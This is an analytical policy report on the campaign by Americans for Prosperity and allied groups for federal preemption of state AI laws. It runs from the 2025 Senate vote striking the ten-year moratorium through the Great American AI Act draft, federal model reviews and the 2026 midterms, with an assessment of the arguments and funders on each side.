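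AFP publicly backed the provision. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes its statement that a patchwork of state laws "would strangle innovation & crush startups". AFP also reported a $20 million campaign for the whole budget bill, but no public figure shows how much of that money, if any, went to the AI provision.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which bans using AI to imitate performers' voices without permission. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed to cut the pause to five years and exempt laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's rights in their name, likeness and voice. The new text also required state laws to place no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, concluded that the amendment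 probably failed to protect the laws it named and that the burden test would cause a lot of litigation.

Blackburn abandoned the deal on June 30. She said it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. At 4:24 the next morning, the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz himself voted to remove it and other supporters had little reason to defend it once the deal had collapsed.

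### A thousand bills

Supporters argued mainly that state laws were becoming a patchwork no small company could follow, and the evidence they cited most was the rising number of proposed laws. AFP counted more than 800 state proposals in March 2025. Thierer counted more than 900 AI bills in April and more than 1,000 in May, compared with 743 in all of 2024.

These figures count bills introduced, and most bills never become law. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which opposed the moratorium, later counted about 100 AI measures that states adopted or enacted in 2025, roughly a tenth of the bills in Thierer's May figure. AFP described its 800 as proposals "to regulate AI", but some AI bills place no burden on developers. A 2025 Montana law protects a right to use computing resources. Some earlier state laws, such as a 2024 New Hampshire statute, restrict only how state agencies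 may use AI.

Even a few state laws could burden the industry if they applied broadly, and the moratorium supporters' strongest example was Colorado's SB 24-205. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while warning that it would create "a complex compliance regime". The law requires developers and users of high-risk AI systems, which help decide matters such as hiring, lending or housing, to take reasonable care against discrimination. Businesses that use these systems must also adopt a risk policy and carry out impact assessments. The law exempts some users with fewer than 50 employees from the heaviest paperwork, but it has no such exemption for small developers. It would therefore cover Thierer's hypothetical entrepreneur in a dorm room if the product had a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants.

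Suppose that entrepreneur sells the screening tool in Colorado and Illinois. Illinois forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, bars them from using postcodes as a stand-in for race, and requires them to tell workers that they are using AI. The seller needs two legal reviews and customers need two sets of notices, but neither law forbids what the other requires. Thierer told Congress that state rules were "contradictory", and his April submission showed that bills defined terms such as "developer" and even "artificial intelligence" differently. Differing definitions raise legal costs, but they seldom make it impossible to comply with both laws.

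The case for the moratorium is weakest on compliance costs. AFP predicted "a massive compliance cost regime" but gave no figure. Thierer's May testimony gave none in its text either, though its footnotes cited a blog post by the economist Will Rinehart and an article by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups. Frazier and Thierer used two pending frontier-model bills, in New York and Illinois, as their example of a patchwork. They conceded that the bills' reporting and audit duties "may not seem too onerous" but said that such costs add up, especially for smaller labs. The New York bill, however, applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

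Official cost estimates did exist for some rules. California's privacy agency expected its draft regulations on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits to cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, and later scaled them back. But that figure covered only one state's rules. Neither AFP nor Thierer offered the estimate needed to support the patchwork argument, which is how much more companies would pay under many state regimes than under a single national one of similar strictness. No one could yet measure the cost of Colorado's law, which was not due to take effect until February 2026.

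Polis later endorsed the moratorium, and Thierer cited him, Newsom and Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut as Democrats who saw the danger of state overreach. Their doubts support his case less than he suggests, because states were already restraining themselves to some extent. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and pressed California's privacy agency to soften its rules. Colorado is better evidence for Thierer, because its legislature ended its 2025 session without amending a law that both the governor and attorney general wanted changed.

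### The Internet Tax Freedom Act as a model

AFP and Thierer both cited the 1998 tax act as proof that a moratorium can protect a young technology, but that act and the AI moratorium have little in common besides the word "moratorium."

| | Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | House AI moratorium, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Tax internet access, or tax online sales more than once or more heavily than other sales | Enforce laws regulating AI or automated decisions, with the exceptions above |
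| First term | Three years | Ten years |
| Existing state measures | States already taxing internet access could continue | States could no longer enforce them, unless an exception applied |
| Provision for learning | A commission to study the question and report to Congress within 18 months | None |

The tax act did not stop states from regulating the internet. In 2002 California passed a law making companies tell people when hackers had stolen their data, and by 2018 every other state had its own version. American internet companies grew enormously while complying with these differing laws. Congress repeatedly extended the tax moratorium and made it permanent in 2016. AFP counted this as a success, but a legislator who wanted only a pause on state AI laws could reasonably have worried that it would become permanent too.

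Thierer's other precedent was a 2004 law that limited federal safety rules for commercial human spaceflight. Congress has extended those limits to 2028. But the law restrains a federal regulator, which can still restrict a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone, or come close to doing so. The AI moratorium had no such exception. If an AI system had caused a disaster in the moratorium's second year, states could not have enforced a civil rule aimed at the cause for another eight years unless Congress acted sooner.

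Frazier and Thierer offered closer parallels in airlines, banking and medical devices, where federal law displaces state regulation and each industry has a federal regulator. They also cited the 1996 telecommunications law, which overrode state barriers to entry in an industry that the Federal Communications Commission already regulated.

### The race with China

Thierer told the House committee that state overreach would undercut American efforts to stay ahead of China. In support, he cited a newspaper op-ed by Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu on Chinese technology, a magazine essay on an AI "Cold War", remarks by the committee's own chairman, and his own writing on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap, capable model had startled American investors that January. His April submission also cited a study from the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Facebook helped fund.

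These sources support the claim that China was close behind. If it was, even a small slowdown for American developers could matter. But none of the sources shows whether state laws were causing one, and in the spring of 2025 no state was enforcing a safety law on frontier models. Illinois's rules on AI in job interviews have no obvious bearing on which country trains the best model. Since 2023, China has itself required the providers of many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. The argument is strongest against future laws like SB 1047, so it supports a much narrower ban than the one the House passed.

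### The laws at risk and R Street's replies

Haykel reviewed 16 state laws and judged that the moratorium would probably void six of them, including Colorado's act, Illinois's hiring rules, and a Utah law that requires some businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. It might also void eight more, among them the ELVIS Act, New York and Utah limits on addictive social media feeds for children, and Texans' right to opt out of automated profiling. The other two, which govern state agencies' own use of AI, looked safe. Haykel chose the laws to illustrate five policy areas, so the proportions don't describe state AI law as a whole, but the examples show how far the moratorium's wording reached beyond recent AI products. Haykel accepted that preemption could spare small firms some costs, but objected that Congress would remove state protections without replacing them.

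R Street replied that plenty would remain, since states could still enforce their general laws and pass new ones that did not single AI out. After-the-fact enforcement depends on such laws, but the House text might not have preserved them. Frazier and Thierer suggested that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its anti-discrimination law "for all automated decision-making systems". But the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name, so the law they suggested might well have been unenforceable. To be safe, the state would have had to write a rule for all lending decisions, whether made by a person or a machine, and even that rule would have depended on a court reading the exceptions as R Street did.

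The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes an opinion piece by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. He called the ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might transform the world within two years. He wanted Congress to require frontier developers to publish how they test their models for serious risks. He warned that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy as a backstop.

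Frazier and Thierer answered that the bill did not stop Congress from legislating later, and that in the 1990s Congress had removed state barriers without creating a new regulatory regime. Both points are true, but Thierer had recommended a moratorium because he doubted that Congress could agree on a framework. The threat of 50 state regimes is also one of the few reasons AI companies have to want a federal law, and the moratorium would have removed that threat for a decade.

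A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general made a similar complaint in a letter that called a broad moratorium "irresponsible" while Congress fails to act (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). They enforce the general laws that R Street was counting on, and they did not think those laws were enough.

### The conservative revolt

Some Republicans objected on grounds of states' rights. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said in June that she had voted for the House bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, and would otherwise have opposed it. The bill had passed by one vote, so her opposition alone put the provision in doubt if the bill returned to the House. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium. The Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank, warned that it would override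 state bans on AI-generated pornography, including images of children. The House version's exception for criminal penalties would have preserved many of those bans, but the Senate had dropped it.

Others distrusted the companies that stood to gain. Large technology firms had pushed for the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*, and their support made it hard for AFP to present the measure as a defence of start-ups. "This is how you take on big tech!" Sanders wrote after the vote, in a post quoted in The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). In R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*, Thierer called many Republicans' animus towards Big Tech "the differentiating factor" in the defeat.

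## From a ten-year ban to temporary preemption, July 2025 to December 2026

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. In Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI* (2025), Brent Gardner, the group's head of government affairs, praised the plan for removing "regulatory roadblocks" and asked Congress to write it into law. The plan revived one idea from the moratorium fight, taking broadband money away from states whose AI laws federal officials judged too burdensome. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that the administration had not acted on the threat by November.

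AFP asked for a moratorium again in October, when the White House science office invited comments on federal rules that hold AI back. Americans for Prosperity (2025) complained about outdated federal regulations but named none in force that it wanted repealed, and it soon turned to the states. It called for "a temporary federal moratorium on new AI-related regulations" until there was a national framework. This was milder than the House text of May, which also covered existing laws. AFP added that a moratorium "would not infringe upon state authority", which is hard to accept because the aim was to stop states from legislating.

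California had just passed the kind of law AFP wanted to prevent. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require an outside audit or forbid the release of a dangerous model. California probably couldn't have enforced SB 53 if the House moratorium had become law in July.

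### The defence bill and Trump's order

In November the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Trump supported him, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork". But outside a budget bill, such a provision would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democratic support (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025). On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). The White House then returned to an executive order that had leaked in November (Axios, *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*, 2025).

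Trump signed the order on December 11. A president cannot cancel state laws, and only Congress can pass a statute that overrides them, so the order relied on powers the president already had, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) explained. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and cut some broadband funding to the states that had them. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain how far its existing power to police deception overrode some state laws. The order also directed White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

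By the following June, only the Justice Department had met its deadline, according to an article for the Washington Legal Foundation by Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom. Commerce had published neither its list nor its funding policy, and the Federal Communications Commission could not begin its work without the list.

The task force got one result. In April Elon Musk's company X.AI sued to block Colorado's law on high-risk AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement soon after. Colorado legislators then advanced a bill to replace the law with a narrower one. The case is weak evidence of how courts would treat a state that fought back, because Colorado's governor and attorney general had publicly committed in June 2024 to revising the law. California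 looked like a harder opponent. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said "We will see them in court" in a statement quoted in PBS News' *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*.

### AFP's letter of January 2026

Because the order could not preempt anything by itself, AFP went back to Congress. On January 28, 2026, AFP and 42 other organisations signed a letter, which AFP published as *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Alliance for the Future, another signatory, says in *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* that AFP organised the effort.

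Only three of the 43 belong to the Koch network itself: AFP, the LIBRE Initiative and Concerned Veterans for America. At least two more, the Abundance Institute and R Street, are grantees, though the Trust's money matters far more to Abundance. Four are trade associations. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association represent technology companies, and the Insights Association represents market researchers. The other 34 include 11 think tanks that work on state policy, such as the Goldwater Institute in Arizona, and taxpayer, consumer and conservative groups. Some of these 34 may also have received Koch money.

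One of the letter's 34 signatories, Build American AI, is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The letter is good evidence that AFP can assemble a coalition. But few of the signatories represent start-ups, so it is poor evidence that the coalition speaks for them.

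The signatories asked Congress for "a targeted federal approach that temporarily preempts certain state laws" specific to AI. The restriction to AI-specific laws is a real concession compared with the 2025 moratorium, because it would protect general statutes on fraud or discrimination that the House text had left in doubt. But the letter gives no length for "temporarily" and no list or test for "certain", so a member of Congress could have supported a ten-year ban on nearly every state AI law and still claimed to be following it. The signatories also proposed no federal duties to replace the state ones. Congress would write a framework later, while existing laws continued to apply.

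They also complained both that fifty states will produce fifty sets of rules and that "a small number of states" will set the standard for everyone. These complaints are in tension, because if California's rules become the national norm, companies face one main regime and the patchwork costs them less. That leaves the democratic objection that voters in Texas never chose California's legislators. This objection is reasonable, and SB 53 gave it some support, since New York and Illinois soon passed similar frontier laws.

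In March the White House published a framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Four days later, AFP, LIBRE and Abundance were among the groups that endorsed it in a letter released by Independent Women (2026). R Street did not sign that letter, but this is weak evidence about its views. This time the groups accepted that states should enforce their laws on child protection, fraud and consumer protection, and asked for "a consistent national standard for AI development".

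### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which shared that focus on development. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at cyberattacks, had persuaded her.

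The draft would stop states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their general laws and common-law remedies would still apply.

In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would take on federal duties, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. They would have to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. They would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor to judge whether the plan was good enough and whether they were following it. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The three-year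 limit applies only to the preemption, so the duties would outlast it.

| Proposal | State laws it would stop | Federal duties on companies in return |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | For ten years, most laws regulating AI or automated decisions | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | For five years, similar laws, with conditional exceptions for child safety and likeness | None |
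| AFP's letter, January 2026 | For an unstated time, "certain" AI-specific laws | None until Congress writes a framework |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | For three years, laws specifically on model development | Published risk plans, incident reports and audits for the largest developers |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care, with federal power to block unsafe models |

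Much of the draft's federal half came from state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft included many of the safety provisions in the California, New York and Illinois laws, with changes to definitions and penalties. This complicates the argument that Congress needs a pause on state laws to learn, because Congress learned from laws that a pause would have blocked.

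Accounts differed on what would happen to those three laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would not override them. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" them, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Roll Call's reading fits the sponsors' summary, which puts the preemption clause under the heading "federalization." A state attorney general could enforce the new federal standards, but not a stricter state version.

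The draft met only some of the Koch network's aims. Its preemption was temporary and targeted, as requested in the January letter, and it left in place the general laws that after-the-fact enforcement depends on. It also addressed AFP's old complaint that Congress had never authorised Biden's reporting rule. But audits of safety plans apply before anyone has been hurt, and permissionless innovation is meant to avoid such requirements. NetChoice, which had signed both letters, warned that the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets. Signing those letters did not commit AFP, Abundance or R Street to accepting audits in exchange for preemption.

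### Where development ends and use begins

Opponents attacked the draft from several sides. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" and listed harms the draft ignored, including housing discrimination, deepfakes and AI companions for young people. Most of these harms arise from the use of AI, which the draft left to the states to regulate. The objection therefore depends on whether development and use could be kept separate in practice.

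In a letter published as Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), more than 130 organisations and individuals, including Public Citizen, argued that a rule about a model's behaviour becomes a rule about its development, because a company that must stop its model from explaining how to build a bioweapon has to train it differently. They expected companies to make this argument against nearly every state AI law. An attorney general with a small budget might then give up before a court ruled.

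The draft would let a state ban offering the public a chatbot that gives bioweapon instructions, even if the cheapest way to comply is to retrain the model, because it expressly leaves states free to regulate what happens at or after release. It would clearly block a law requiring developers to remove dangerous biology papers from their training data, and probably also one requiring them to test a model for bioweapon skills before release. On a natural reading, then, most consumer protection laws are safer than the letter suggests, but states would lose the power to require precautions during development. That power matters most to people who fear that a model could do irreversible damage soon after release.

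The fear of litigation is more persuasive, because a doubtful argument can still take years to defeat. The signatories weakened their case by denying that the preemption had narrowed, although it had gone from ten years to three and no longer covered ordinary automated decisions. They also wrote that the draft would not make a single company keep a dangerous product off the market. No official could veto a release, but auditors would assess whether a company's safeguards were adequate, and attorneys general could ask a court to stop violations.

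AI safety groups were less hostile to the federal half. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to catastrophic risk and supported the audits, but he opposed the bargain because "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had already run advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states also objected, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. The Texas conservative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter". Anthropic wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states.

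### Washington begins to hold back models

While AFP and its allies were worrying about California's government, the federal government gained some influence over which models Americans could use. Days before the House draft appeared, Trump signed an order asking developers of frontier models to let the government review them for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

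On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare described these events as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A company can still decline a review, but it now knows that the government can force it to withdraw a model afterwards.

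This comes closer to a permission requirement than Biden's reporting rules did. It also lacks features that make licensing laws tolerable to companies, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the review framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). SB 53, by contrast, gives California no power to take a model off the market.

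AFP's Foundation argued in 2023 that only Congress could regulate AI. By that standard, the case against these controls is stronger than the case against Biden's. The January and March letters came before the controls, so they aren't evidence of whether AFP, Abundance or R Street would hold Trump to the same standard. A defender of permissionless innovation could argue that a model that demonstrably helps attackers falls under Thierer's exception for serious harm. But because the process is secret, outsiders can't check whether the government has proved that a model does this.

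The episode also undercuts an assumption behind preemption, which is that moving authority to Washington would lighten the burden on developers. The Institute for Law & AI drew a different lesson from the controls on Anthropic. It argued for legislation that would set out stronger federal powers and preempt less state law than the House draft.

### Preemption after the midterms

By September, Senate negotiators were considering a bigger trade. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws but imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described the bill as the most likely route to action that year but found the negotiators divided over how far to go.

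House leaders disagreed on whether to regulate. Speaker Mike Johnson said the leading labs could slow down on their own if they wanted to, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act immediately, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold (2026) that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably in the weeks after them.

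Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January 2027, but Trump can still veto their bills. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the election but thought a federal standard had become possible. Londono (2026) wrote *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that Charles Koch co-founded in the 1970s. Londono thought Trump's veto power created a chance for light regulation that both sides could accept.

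In early December 2026 there is still no general federal preemption of state AI laws, and SB 53 remains in force. Democrats now decide which bills reach the floor, and most of them will want something in return for giving up state authority. The version AFP requested in January, with preemption first and a framework later, has become the least likely to pass. A bill closer to the House draft has better prospects, but the president would have to sign it, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that his aides have been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

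### Business interests and donors

Critics often explain the preemption campaign by pointing to who profits from it. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) attributed the motives to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". Alvarez showed that large AI companies and their trade groups had asked the White House for preemption and then lobbied for the 2025 moratorium. However, her evidence is about technology companies, and Koch Inc. is not mainly a technology company.

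Koch Inc. refines oil and trades natural gas, which many new data centres burn for power. Its subsidiary Molex makes connectors for servers, and Koch has begun to build data centres itself. Koch would gain from a construction boom, and this interest closely matches AFP's request that Congress "remove permitting barriers to build infrastructure" for AI. But AFP was campaigning for faster energy permits before it took up AI, so the request could reflect a long-held conviction, a long-standing business interest, or both.

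Commercial interest explains the support for preemption less well. Laws such as SB 53 apply to frontier developers, and Koch Inc. isn't one, although as a large employer it could save money if states dropped their rules on AI in hiring. The bill that Trump's December order requested would also have left most state laws on data centre infrastructure in place, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*. Such a bill would do little for a company that wants to build that infrastructure in a state that opposes it. The belief in permissionless innovation, which Koch-funded scholars were promoting in 2014, explains AFP's position on state AI laws at least as well as Koch's financial interests do. Proving a commercial motive would require more evidence, such as internal correspondence or a case in which AFP dropped its principles when they became expensive for Koch.

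Supporters of light regulation make a similar charge. The groups behind the March letter blamed state bills on "a fear-based narrative pushed by activists", and others on their side point to the activists' donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which pays for a large share of AI safety work. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards and that Carson helps lead.

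These gifts are large, and it is fair to ask whether Anthropic's is meant to keep out poorer rivals, which may be unable to afford rules that a rich company can. That motive is less convincing because SB 53 and the House draft both set a $500 million revenue threshold that exempts small rivals from the costliest duties. Anthropic would also have to pay for its own audits.
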